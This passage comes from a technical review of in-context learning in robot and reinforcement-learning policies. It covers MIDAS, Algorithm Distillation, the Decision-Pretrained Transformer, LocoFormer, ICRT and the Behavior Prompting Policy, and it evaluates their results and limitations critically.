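The changes to the network and the pretraining helped with different tasks. Without pretraining, MIDAS already did much better than VIMA on tasks 05 and 17, and most of that gain remained when Li and colleagues removed the extra connection around T5. The most likely reason is that MIDAS predicts the numbers in sequence, although Jiang and colleagues had found no benefit from this in early tests. Pretraining helped with the demonstration tasks. Averaged over tasks 09, 10 and 11, VIMA scored 47.1%, MIDAS without pretraining 52.1% and the full MIDAS 90.6%. On the other 14 tasks, pretraining made almost no difference (93.6% without it and 93.4% with it).

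Longer training does not explain the gain. Li and colleagues trained VIMA and the version of MIDAS without pretraining for the same total of 155,000 steps, and the two models scored 48.4% and 48.6% on new tasks.

In a second control, Li and colleagues also pretrained the policy on inverse dynamics, predicting actions from past and future observations, but they placed those observations in its history and hid the prompt. This version scored only 17.5% on twist and zero on task 10. The policy had to practise inferring actions from pictures in its prompt; learning to infer them from its history was not enough. Raparthy and colleagues found much the same with game agents, which made good use of a demonstration only if their training sequences had contained several recordings.

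MIDAS needed both the pretraining and the extra connection to score 100% on twist. It scored 20.5% with the connection alone and 22.0% with pretraining alone. A version that replaced T5 with VL-T5, a similar model pretrained on images as well as text, also reached 100% after pretraining, without the connection. These results are good evidence that T5 was losing the angle, and that even a policy that received the angle needed pretraining to use it.

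The 41% on task 10 is much less stable. With 200 attempts, chance alone makes such a score uncertain by about 3.5 points, but changes to the model or its training data moved it much further. It was 35.5% with 2 million weights, 0.5% with 4 million and 6.0% with 43 million. Training on half the data gave 12.5%, while training on a tenth gave 39.0%. The best result, 85.5%, came from a version that used VIMA's cross-attention, but this version scored only 19.5% on twist. Li and colleagues suggest that it relied on the objects' bounding boxes, which contain the positions needed for task 10 but not the angles needed for twist. The pretraining clearly made task 10 possible, but nobody has explained why the success rate varies so much between versions.

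### Holding out all three demonstration tasks

MIDAS had trained on twist, so its perfect score there does not show that it can learn a new kind of task. For a stricter test, Li and colleagues removed twist and follow-order (tasks 09 and 11) from the training data, which already lacked follow-motion (task 10), and tested the model on all three. They also varied the colours and positions in the pretraining prompts. In the second stage, they sometimes replaced an object's picture with a description, such as "the white and purple striped V", a change the table calls "mixed descriptions".

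| Success rate (%) | Twist | Follow motion | Follow order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.5 | 74.0 | 8.0 | 36.2 |
| Without mixed descriptions | 10.0 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 23.3 |
| Pretraining only | 8.0 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| No pretraining | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The policy without pretraining almost never succeeded, so the other policies' ability to follow these demonstrations depended on pretraining. But pretraining alone was not enough. The policy with only pretraining succeeded just 2.0% of the time on follow-motion, where the prompt asks it to copy the motion of one particular object. The second stage taught policies to connect pictures and descriptions with objects on the table, and mixing the two kinds of description helped further.

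The average combines one fairly good result with two poor ones. On follow-order, the full method did worse than the policy that had only been pretrained, and VIMA scored 77% or more after training on that task. If twist uses the five angles from task 03, the 26.5% score is not far above what a policy would get by choosing the right objects and guessing the angle. Task 03 also stayed in the training data, so pretraining included pairs of pictures showing objects before and after a turn.

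### How new were the new tasks?

Li and colleagues describe MIDAS's in-context learning ability as "remarkable". The main objection is that the test closely resembles the pretraining. Every pretraining prompt begins "Follow this motion:", and the prompt for task 10 says "Follow this motion for", then shows the object and the frames. Task 10 was new to VIMA, but MIDAS had been pretrained on something very close to it for 103,000 steps. The new part was having to follow one named object and ignore another that looked different in the frames and on the table. Doing task 10 is therefore closer to recognising a familiar procedure and filling in new details than to learning an unfamiliar one.

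The researchers also rewrote the other two test prompts to make them more like those in pretraining. The original twist prompt defines "twist", gives three pairs of pictures and instructs the robot to twist all objects of a certain description. The new version uses the words "Follow this motion", gives one pair of pictures and names the objects. In the follow-order task, they replaced "Stack objects in this order" with "Follow this motion".

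Li and colleagues reply that the edits add no information about the task, and that anyone can rephrase a prompt with demonstrations in this form. Both points are fair, and the policy still had to get the angle or order from the pictures. But whoever rewrites the prompt has already worked out that the pictures show a motion to copy, which is part of understanding an unfamiliar prompt. The edits may also have made the comparison with the unpretrained policy unfair. That policy had never encountered the phrase "Follow this motion", so if it also received the edited prompts, its 0.7% might partly reflect the wording. Testing both policies on the original prompts would show how much of the result depends on the edits.

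Another limitation is that the images in each pretraining prompt come from the same recording the policy has to reproduce, so every object starts exactly where the demonstration shows it. The policy can succeed by reading positions from the images and moving objects between them. Duan and colleagues avoided this by training on pairs of recordings with different starting layouts. Task 10 does not reveal this weakness, because its object also starts in the position shown in the first frame. Twist does require the policy to apply a demonstration to other objects, and the score on that task was much lower.

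Li and colleagues also built four new two-step tasks: move an object then rotate it, rotate then move, move then stack, and stack then move. They tested policies trained on the full dataset. MIDAS succeeded in 15.0% of attempts on average, with a range of 10.0% to 22.0%, while VIMA and MIDAS without pretraining each succeeded in 0.1%. All four tasks use the prompt from task 10 and start the object where the first frame shows it, so the objections about wording and copying apply here too. But the sequences of steps were new, and the policy could only get them from the frames. Even this low success rate is evidence that MIDAS used its demonstrations, since policies without the pretraining almost never succeeded.

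## Agents that improve from their own trials without weight updates

MIDAS learned about a new task from pictures that someone else supplied. An agent without a demonstration has to find out what works by trying, which is the subject of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be zero most of the time. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counting for less. It has to balance exploration (trying actions with uncertain results) against exploitation (repeating what has worked so far). When a reward arrives late, the agent also has to work out which earlier actions led to it. In-context reinforcement learning keeps these lessons in the context instead of storing them in the weights through a very large number of small updates, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

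### Copying a learner instead of an expert

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to produce this ability by behaviour cloning. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks separately and saved everything it did, from its clumsy first attempts to its nearly perfect last ones. They then trained a transformer on these learning histories to predict each action from everything before it, by lowering

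$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks and $h_{t-1}$ contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is the usual behaviour-cloning loss, except that the history includes rewards and extends over many episodes (separate attempts at the same task). The source algorithm gets better as its history goes on, so the transformer has to predict the next improvement as well as the current behaviour. On a new task it starts with an empty context and fills it with its own attempts. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

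A slot machine with two levers, known as a two-armed bandit, shows what the transformer can pick up. One of the algorithms that Laskin and colleagues copied, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each lever a score and pulls the lever with the higher one. In a common version the score is

$$\bar r + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the lever's average reward, $n$ is how often the algorithm has pulled it and $t$ is the total number of pulls. Suppose the left lever paid 0 on its only pull, and the right lever paid 1, 1 and 0. The left lever scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, and the right one scores 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63. UCB therefore goes back to the left lever despite its worse record, because one pull is little evidence. If the lever pays nothing again, its score drops to 1.27 and UCB returns to the right. A transformer trained on many such histories learns to predict these second looks, and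 so it learns to explore.

An expert who knows which lever of a slot machine is better pulls it every time, so recordings of the expert contain no exploration. A transformer trained on these recordings mostly learns to repeat the last pull. On a new machine, it has to guess its first pull and then tends to stick with that guess. Laskin and colleagues used a model trained this way as a baseline.

The main tests were search problems. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid for 20 steps. It knows its own position but can't see the goal, and it gets a reward only while standing there. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and a single reward. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. Watermaze is a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform, and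 the agent sees only camera images.

The transformer's return rose over successive episodes in all of these environments, while the model trained on expert recordings failed to explore in most of them. In the dark rooms, the transformer eventually matched RL², a 2016 method that trains a network with memory directly by reinforcement learning. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of RL².

The agent also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it had copied, although that algorithm ended with slightly better performance. This is partly because the source algorithm ran many copies in parallel, so each copy's history shows a learner that benefits from the others' experience. Laskin and colleagues also sped up learning by keeping only every tenth episode of a history, which made the learner in the data appear to improve faster. Moeini and colleagues report a similar result by Kirsch and colleagues,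 in which the rate of improvement in the training data directly influenced how fast the agent improved at test time.

The transformer began to improve in context when its context held about one episode, and it needed two to four episodes to become a nearly optimal learner. Laskin and colleagues suggest that earlier models such as Gato did not improve by trial and error because their contexts were much shorter than an episode and they trained on expert data. When the context started with recordings of a mediocre policy, the transformer improved on that policy until it was nearly optimal, while the model trained on expert recordings stayed at about the policy's level.

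It is less clear how far this learning extends beyond the training tasks. In a bandit with ten arms, the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, and RL² did worse. Moeini and colleagues call this the first remarkable generalisation outside the training distribution in the field. But the test made rare tasks common, which is a milder change than introducing a new kind of task. In the dark rooms, only the locations were new. The transformer had learned a search procedure for a family of tasks, much as Garg and colleagues' network learned to fit a family of functions. Moeini and colleagues also mention a more distant transfer, in which an agent from Kirsch and colleagues trained on a simulated four-legged walker and could then solve a task with a pole on a cart.

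### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the optimal action $a^*$ rather than another learner's next action. The model receives the current state $s$ and a set $D$ of past interactions with the task. These interactions can be random or poor, because the label does not come from them. This method requires knowing the optimal action in every training task, though labels from an agent that had learned each task by reinforcement learning worked about as well.

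In a version of Dark Room with 100 steps per episode, Lee and colleagues gave the model data from random wandering that had earned an average return of 1.1. The model then earned 61.5 on goals absent from training. If the wandering had reached the goal even once, the model went straight there. Algorithm Distillation gained less from the same data because it learns to improve somewhat on the behavior in its context, not necessarily to act optimally right away.

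The model could also outperform the algorithm that generated its training contexts. In one experiment, the rewards of the arms followed a hidden linear rule, which that algorithm did not use. The model nevertheless performed almost as well as a specialised algorithm that is given the relationship between the arms.

Nothing in this training rewards exploration, yet the model explored about as well as algorithms designed for it. Probability theory explains why. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true probability of each action being optimal, given the evidence:

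$$P(a^* \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(a^* \mid s, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid D),$$

where $\tau$ stands for the possible tasks. This is the same average over tasks as in the Bayesian account of regression. Drawing an action from it is equivalent to drawing one task with probability $P(\tau \mid D)$ and then doing what is best in that task. Statisticians call this posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in the case of bandits, and it is known to be an efficient way to explore.

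Suppose there are two equally common kinds of slot machine. In kind A the left lever pays 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and in kind B it is the other way round. After one pull of the left lever that pays nothing, the probability of kind A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

An ideal model therefore pulls the left lever 20% of the time. If it tries the right lever and gets a reward, the probability of kind A falls to about 6%. If the model samples from its prediction, it explores in proportion to its uncertainty. If it always took the most likely action, it would stop exploring much sooner.

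Posterior sampling draws one task and acts on it for a whole episode, but in tasks with several steps, a model that samples a new task at every step may switch between possible goals. Lee and colleagues therefore proved the equivalence with posterior sampling for a modified version of the model that also receives its own earlier actions in the episode. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. It also assumes that whoever collected the interactions had no hidden knowledge of the task, because an expert's choices would reveal the answer.

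### Does it really sample from the posterior?

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested trained models against two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet. In simple bandits, only each arm's number of pulls and total reward should matter. They therefore sorted the interactions by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with values close to their average, and checked whether the model's action probabilities changed. They used 5,000 randomly drawn tasks for each setting.

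The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed all of these tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition held. In bandits with bell-shaped or yes-or-no rewards, every p-value was below $10^{-79}$. The largest p-value in any test was 0.0002, in a linear bandit with 25 interactions.

The other condition is the martingale property, which was also used in the earlier test of language models. Here it means that adding the model's own generated actions and rewards to its context should not change its action probabilities on average. The original model can't generate rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict them. One variant failed the test in every setting, and the other failed in all but two.

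Chen and colleagues rebuilt the network so that order could not affect it, but it still failed when they replaced the rewards and failed their test of the martingale property. Sensitivity to order was therefore not the main cause of these failures.

These results rule out exact posterior sampling in the tested models, but they don't contradict Lee and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a perfect fit that real networks don't achieve. Tiny p-values also don't mean the errors are large, since 5,000 samples can reveal a very small difference. One variant performed almost as well as Thompson sampling in bandits with bell-shaped reward distributions, even though it violated both conditions. The martingale tests also used only one starting context for each combination of bandit, context length and data collection method. The theory remains a good explanation of why predicting the best action leads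 to exploration, but a model's good performance is not evidence that it computes a posterior.

### Which agents count as learning in context

Both methods meet Moeini and colleagues' criterion of in-context improvement, but many policies that look similar do not. A return-conditioned policy such as Decision Transformer (2021) receives a target score and predicts the actions that went with such a score in its training data. A higher target selects a different behaviour from the data, but the policy doesn't learn from its own failed attempts. A goal-conditioned policy is told what to achieve. Given the coordinates of the goal in Dark Room, it could walk there in the first episode without having to learn the location by trial and error. VIMA is closer to this type, because its prompt specifies the task.

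Whether an agent belongs in this category depends on its behaviour, not on the kind of network it uses. Some return-conditioned methods improve in context, and Moeini and colleagues include them in their survey. These methods put several episodes in the context. Without strong assumptions, a model given only one episode provably can't improve on the policies that produced its data or combine parts of poor attempts into a good one.

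The survey divides pretraining into two types. Supervised pretraining, which both methods above use, trains a network to predict actions in recorded data. Reinforcement pretraining lets the network act in many tasks and rewards it for its results, usually over several episodes between which it keeps its memory. RL² was an early example. Reinforcement pretraining doesn't need recordings of a learner or labels of optimal actions, but it requires a lot of interaction and tends to be unstable with transformers.

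The pretraining method affects what the results mean. Krishnamurthy and colleagues object that in-context reinforcement learning is unsurprising when a model has been trained on the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents or experts. Moeini and colleagues accept that this may be fair for supervised pretraining. They reply that reinforcement pretraining doesn't specify how to get the reward, so any learning procedure inside the network emerges without being specified either.

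Early agents of this second type did well only on tasks similar to those in training. One hypothesis is that they identified the nearest training task and acted as if they were doing it, which would be task recognition. Why later agents generalise better is an open question. Progress in robot manipulation was also limited when the survey appeared in early 2025. Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, has 45 kinds of manipulation for training and five new ones for testing, but the success the survey reports is on variations of the 45 training kinds.

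### When old experience misleads

More experience helps only while the task stays the same. Suppose an agent has pulled the right lever of a kind-B machine 100 times and been paid 80 times. The machine then turns into kind A without warning. Each payment from the right lever multiplies the odds in favour of kind B by four, and each failure divides them by four, so the first 100 pulls have multiplied the odds by $4^{60}$. An agent that assumes the machine never changes would need about 100 more pulls, mostly unpaid, to get back to even odds. If its context held only the last 20 pulls, it would need about ten.

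Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey this problem. They measure the value of an item $c$ in the context $C$ by how much it changes the expected return:

$$\nu_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(C) - Q_t(C \setminus \{c\})\big],$$

where $Q_t(C)$ is the return the agent can expect from time $t$ with that context, and $C \setminus \{c\}$ is the context without the item. A negative value means that the agent would do better without it. The same recording can be helpful, then harmful, then helpful again if the old conditions return, so simply deleting the oldest material is not a complete solution. Similarity to the present scene is no safe guide either, because the scene can look the same after the reward has changed.

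Average return can hide this weakness. Two agents may have the same average even though one recovers at once after a change and the other fails badly but does well between changes. Run and Ding therefore recommend measuring how fast an agent recovers and how much outdated context harms it. They also propose a more basic check, giving the agent the same observation with different contexts to see whether its actions change in the direction the evidence supports.

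### Language models that receive only a score

The agents described so far were small networks trained for this purpose. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary language models can do the same. They had a model attempt a task, added the attempt and a numerical reward, but no written criticism, to the prompt, and had the model try again. The prompt also included an instruction to explore (give an answer unlike the earlier ones), to exploit (give the best answer in light of them) or to choose between the two.

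In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 up to 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and used GPT-4.1 itself to score the steps. The model solved 90% of the problems when it alternated between exploring and exploiting, and 84% when it could choose between them. It solved 49% with independent attempts and 44% to 47% with methods based on written self-criticism. These percentages count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, even if later attempts failed.

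In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation with 30 kinds of science experiment, the environment supplied the rewards. After enough attempts, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with this method than with the alternatives.

Other tests suggest that the rewards mattered. Performance dropped when the researchers set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Prompting for a different answer each time, without rewards, worked much less well than the full method, so variety alone does not explain the gain. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the attention heads examined attended significantly more or less to attempts with high rewards, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

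Song and colleagues write that the method consistently beat the alternatives, but their results include exceptions. The version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering solved 80.0% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with rewards and 83.3% with written self-criticism.

Exploration seems to be a weak point. Song and colleagues note in their review of earlier work on bandits that language models often needed artificial help and still did not match standard algorithms. Their own results give little evidence on whether this has changed. Always telling the model to exploit was among the best settings, so these tasks may need little deliberate exploration. A language model also knows a lot about arithmetic and science before its first attempt, whereas it can't know from training which lever of a bandit gives the highest reward.

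### Robots that find out what body they have

A robot can also learn how its body works from its own experience. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy to walk or roll with many bodies. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, masses and motors over wide ranges. The policy receives no description of its body, so it has to infer from the effects of its commands whether, for example, a leg is heavy or a motor is weak.

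Liu and colleagues pretrained their policy with reinforcement learning. In each training run, the robot practised for a random length of time, making as many attempts as would fit, and then made a final attempt. It kept its memory after a fall. The policy issues 50 commands per second, so five seconds of experience takes up 250 steps. To limit computation, the network processes its history in segments and saves the results for reuse. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, the policy can use information from up to 896 steps back, or about 18 seconds, whereas earlier walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds of history.

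The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average distance covered towards a goal.

| Policy | G1 (humanoid) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | Spot (four legs) | Average of ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
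| Recurrent network, same training | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Transformer told the body's measurements, short memory | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Separate specialist for each robot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Practice helped most on TRON1, which fell in its early attempts and gradually learned to stay upright. Most of the other robots had little room to improve, because the policy also adapts during its first attempt. The table doesn't isolate the effect of a long memory, since the transformer with a short memory also received different information. In a separate test with twice the range of physical variation used in training, all four types of robot stayed up longer with more practice time.

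The same policy ran on real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two to three seconds, although none of the robots used in training had three legs. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place at first and then found that large swings of the thighs moved it forward. This took seven to eight seconds according to the main text, but tens of seconds according to a caption. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. These are accounts of individual runs, without success rates, but they show in-context improvement on physical robots. A few months earlier, Moeini and colleagues had described the whole field as still limited to simulation.

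LocoFormer's context contains states and actions but no rewards, and its task varies only in the commanded speed and direction, so it learns how its body responds rather than what it is supposed to do. Training it took 500 times as much computation as training a specialist for one robot, and its developers had to design the family of simulated bodies by hand.

Robots that navigate or handle objects with cameras have a similar problem. An early solution was *GNM* (2022), a navigation policy for different robots that infers a robot's configuration and dynamics from its recent observations, so that nobody has to enter its size or turning circle. For robot arms, the position of the camera matters as well. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) explains why vision-language-action models often fail when someone moves it. They see the scene from the camera's position but must give commands relative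 to the robot's base. The conversion between the two is

$$p_{\text{base}} = R\,p_{\text{camera}} + t,$$

where $p$ is a point's position, $R$ is the camera's rotation and $t$ is its displacement. Most models never receive $R$ and $t$, so they memorise the conversion for the cameras they trained with.

Suppose the camera looks straight down and "up" in the image has always meant "away from the base". Someone then rotates the camera a quarter turn, so that moving away from the base appears as moving right. A block to the right of the gripper in the image is now really in front of it, but the model still sends the arm to the right. One small test movement would reveal the mistake, because if the arm moves away from its base and the gripper shifts right in the image, the camera must have turned.

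*In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that generates its own interactions, from which its policy infers properties of the set-up such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's shape. The weights stay fixed, whereas the usual remedy is to collect new data and fine-tune the model for every new set-up. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, the model instead estimates the camera's position from the images, and a fixed formula converts the action. In both cases the robot still gets its task from an instruction, so it adapts how it carries out a command, as in LocoFormer.

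## Prompting a robot with one recorded demonstration

A person can specify a task by steering the arm through it once and putting the whole recording at the start of the policy's input, instead of giving an instruction. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with a real arm in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, using a policy they called the In-Context Robot Transformer (ICRT).

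VIMA's demonstrations were pictures without actions. An ICRT demonstration contains what the robot recorded at every step: images from a wrist camera and a side camera, the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and the movement that followed. The network condenses the images and gripper readings of one step into a state token $s$ and the movement into an action token $a$. Its input is

$$s'_1, a'_1, \dots, s'_L, a'_L,\ s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t,$$

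where the tokens with primes come from the demonstration and the others from the robot's current attempt. From this sequence it predicts the next 16 movements, and it can update them about 40 times a second.

Fu and colleagues joined several recordings of one task into a sequence of 512 steps and used at least the first recording as the prompt. They trained the network to predict only the actions that came after the prompt. When they also trained it to predict the actions inside the prompt, its average score fell from 79.2% to 22.5%. They suspect that this taught the network to act on the scene alone, because it has no earlier recording to use when predicting the actions in the first one.

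The main dataset had 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks, built from six kinds of movement: picking, placing, stacking, pushing, poking, and opening or closing drawers. Every scene allowed more than two tasks, so the network could not identify the right one from the scene alone. The network first trained on about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a public collection from many laboratories. It scored 73.3% when trained on only the main dataset and zero when trained on only the DROID recordings. Many DROID scenes allow just one task, which lets a policy ignore its prompt. This may not fully explain the zero, because a policy that merely ignored its prompt should sometimes have picked up the right object by luck, and this one made no progress on any test task.

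Fu and colleagues tested ICRT on six pick-and-place tasks and six poking tasks, with up to four distracting objects on the table. They compared it with a policy that received a goal image and with fine-tuned versions of two general robot models, Octo and OpenVLA.

| Average score (%) | Pick and place | Poke | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRT | 65.0 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Goal image | 33.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
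| Octo | 5.0 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| OpenVLA | 11.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

The score for each kind of task comes from 30 attempts, and the robot earned half a point for picking up the right object even if it then misplaced it. Prompting with the goal image was unlikely to work in the poking tasks, because the table looks almost the same before and after a poke.

Fu and colleagues count a task as new if it applies a movement from training to a new object, and half of the test tasks used target objects that had appeared in the training data. The demonstration therefore had to show the policy which familiar movement to make and which objects to use, which is closer to task recognition than to task learning. In an extra test with five attempts per task, ICRT succeeded in 40% to 80% of attempts at two movements that were not in its training, dropping an object after grasping it and placing one object to the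 right of another. But both movements resemble ones it had trained on.

### A policy that searches the demonstration

Recording and testing on a real robot is slow, so Fu and colleagues could not vary the number of training tasks. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) built faster tests, two of them in simulation, that let them vary this number. They also designed the Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP), which has a prompt encoder and an action decoder.

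The prompt encoder cuts the demonstration into chunks, typically a second long. Each chunk keeps one set of camera images, the robot's pose at that moment and all the actions up to the next chunk. Attention condenses each chunk into one vector, so a 20-second demonstration becomes 20 vectors. The encoder then uses cross-attention, as VIMA's controller does, to mix the chunks that best match the robot's current observation.

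The action decoder is a diffusion model. It learns to remove random noise added to the expert's actions, given the current observation and the information from the prompt. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 16 steps to produce a short sequence of actions.

ICRT instead predicts each movement directly and trains on the absolute error. Suppose half the recordings pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. Every prediction between those two paths then has the same average error of 10 cm, including one that hits the obstacle. A diffusion model can learn both paths and sample one of them. MIDAS solved a similar problem by predicting the numbers in an action one after another.

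At each training step, Patel and colleagues used one recording as the prompt and trained BPP to predict actions at moments from other recordings of the same task. The positions of the objects or the drawing board varied between recordings, as in Duan and colleagues' pairs of block-stacking demonstrations. Nobody had to mark which moments in two recordings correspond. The task labels determine what a prompt can control. If recordings with two different grasps share a label, training does not teach the policy to use the grasp shown in the prompt.

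### Drawings and tabletop tasks

Drawing is a demanding test of prompting because the policy has to follow the whole demonstration. In the simulated benchmark, a program generated 2,000 drawings from lines, curves and ovals, each recorded five times at different board angles. For the test, people drew 50 new figures. BPP received one recording of a figure and had to draw that figure on a board at another angle.

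The error is the Chamfer distance, in pixels. One common version of it, for the set $A$ of drawn points and the set $B$ of target points, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\right).$$

The metric averages the distance from each drawn point to the nearest target point, which penalises stray marks, and the distance from each target point to the nearest drawn point, which penalises missing marks. A long straight line drawn three pixels to one side of its target scores about 3.

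BPP's average error on the new figures was 3.43 pixels, 80.7% lower than that of a policy with the same decoder that was given a picture of the finished drawing. That policy's error was therefore about 18 pixels. It did well on drawings from its training, so it could use a picture to recall a familiar drawing but not to work out the strokes of a new one.

Patel and colleagues repeated the test with a real arm holding a marker. They collected 1,000 training drawings, 800 with a scripted robot and 200 by hand, using a gripper with an iPhone attached that records demonstrations without a robot. On six new figures, BPP's error was 47.9% lower than the goal-image policy's. The real difference in quality was probably larger, because the goal-image policy often produced near-random strokes, which can still get a moderate Chamfer distance if they cover roughly the right area.

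The tabletop tests extend LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. In the first test, the robot picks up one of two identical bowls and puts it in one of nine places. Training excluded ten pairings of bowl position and destination, though each position and each destination had appeared separately. In the second test, the robot performs two actions in a row, such as turning on the stove and then putting a bowl on it. Training excluded ten of these sequences.

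Here Patel and colleagues compared BPP with a policy that had the same decoder but was prompted with a sentence. BPP improved success by 13.2% on the new pairings and by 10.7% on the new sequences. The improvement on sequences rose to 20.8% when no training example of the second action began with the first already done. In that version, training might include putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, but never with a drawer already open. BPP also performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model with large-scale pretraining, which BPP lacked.

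The language policy received a sentence naming both steps, which was enough to identify the task. The demonstration also shows how each step looks to the robot and where the hand should go. This extra information helps little on familiar tasks. On the original LIBERO tasks, which were all in the training data, BPP succeeded in 97.5% of attempts and the language policy in 96.2%.

### More tasks or more recordings

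With the total number of recordings fixed, Patel and colleagues got better results on new drawings when the recordings covered more drawings, with fewer recordings of each. Adding more drawings at five recordings each also helped, but this increased the amount of data as well as the variety. The error kept falling until there were about 1,000 training drawings. With few training drawings, BPP copied new figures poorly, which resembles the diversity threshold Raventós and colleagues found in regression. In the tabletop tests, where there are far fewer possible tasks, a few hundred tasks were enough for demonstrations to be useful.

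The complexity of the training drawings also affected the results. After training on simple figures of one to three parts, BPP did badly on complex new ones. Training only on figures of four to six parts gave the best results, but those recordings are longer and so take more work to collect.

To test training on very few tasks, Patel and colleagues trained BPP and a language policy to fold a sweater in three ways. They collected about 150 recordings of each fold and about 1,000 more of corrections. The sweater always started flat, so nothing in the scene indicated which fold was wanted. The test used new recordings of the same three folds, with 25 attempts for each.

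| Fold | Success with language (%) | Success with a demonstration (%) | Failures with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 96 | 76 | 4 dropped sleeves, 2 wrong folds |
| Right sleeve | 100 | 100 | none |
| Bottom up | 100 | 60 | 6 folds of the right sleeve, 4 switches to the left sleeve partway |

Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to confusion about the task, since BPP usually performed the wrong fold competently. It did so in 12 of the 16 failures, but in the other four the robot dropped the sleeve, which the language policy did only once.

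Their explanation is that a demonstration contains many details that are irrelevant to which of the three folds to make, such as how long the person took and how the sweater lay. A policy trained on only three tasks can come to rely on such details, for instance a background that happened to be common in recordings of one fold. A policy prompted with sentences gets the same few sentences every time. This explanation fits the drawing results, but nobody ran a controlled test of diversity by training the same policy on 30 or 300 folds. *Instant-Fold* (2026) describes a policy that works out from one human demonstration how and in what order to fold a piece of cloth, so cloth itself is not the obstacle. That policy was trained entirely in simulation and also works on a real robot.

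### Finding the matching moment

BPP's attention shows which part of the demonstration the policy uses at each moment. When BPP copied a new drawing, its attention moved steadily along the recording, staying on the chunk closest to the robot's own progress. In the tabletop tasks, its attention jumped from one milestone to the next, such as the next object to grasp or the place to put it. Patel and colleagues conclude that the policy looks up the matching moment in the demonstration and uses what comes next as a nearby goal. With a goal image, the policy instead has to plan the whole drawing from its final state.

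Attention patterns alone are weak evidence, because a network can attend to something without using it. Patel and colleagues got stronger evidence by erasing the last three seconds of the robot's drawing halfway through an attempt. In the example they show, the attention jumped back from chunk 11 to chunk 7, which matched what remained of the drawing, and then moved forward again. The recovery was far from complete. BPP's average error rose from 3.35 to 8.83, and ICRT's rose from 5.07 to 15.54. ICRT keeps its whole attempt in its context, so its input still contained the erased strokes, whereas BPP uses only a short recent history.

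A short history could cause problems in tasks where the scene doesn't show how far the robot has got. A half-finished drawing, an open drawer and a folded sleeve all show progress. But if the task were to stir a pot three times, the pot would look the same after each stir, and the policy could lose its place in the demonstration.

Patel and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones the drawing policy needed. The policy could not find its place without images. It still worked without actions, but copied new figures less accurately. Including the cursor's position did not help, because the cursor is visible in the images. Keeping fewer than one image per second made it hard for the policy to follow new drawings.

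Imperfect demonstrations raised the error less. Slowing the recording down by a quarter raised it from 3.43 to 3.64, shaky strokes to 3.69, and three inserted pauses to 4.26. Pauses serve no purpose in these drawings, so this test can't show whether the policy would reproduce a pause that does, such as waiting for glue to set, an example Huang and colleagues give.

### What explains the advantage over ICRT

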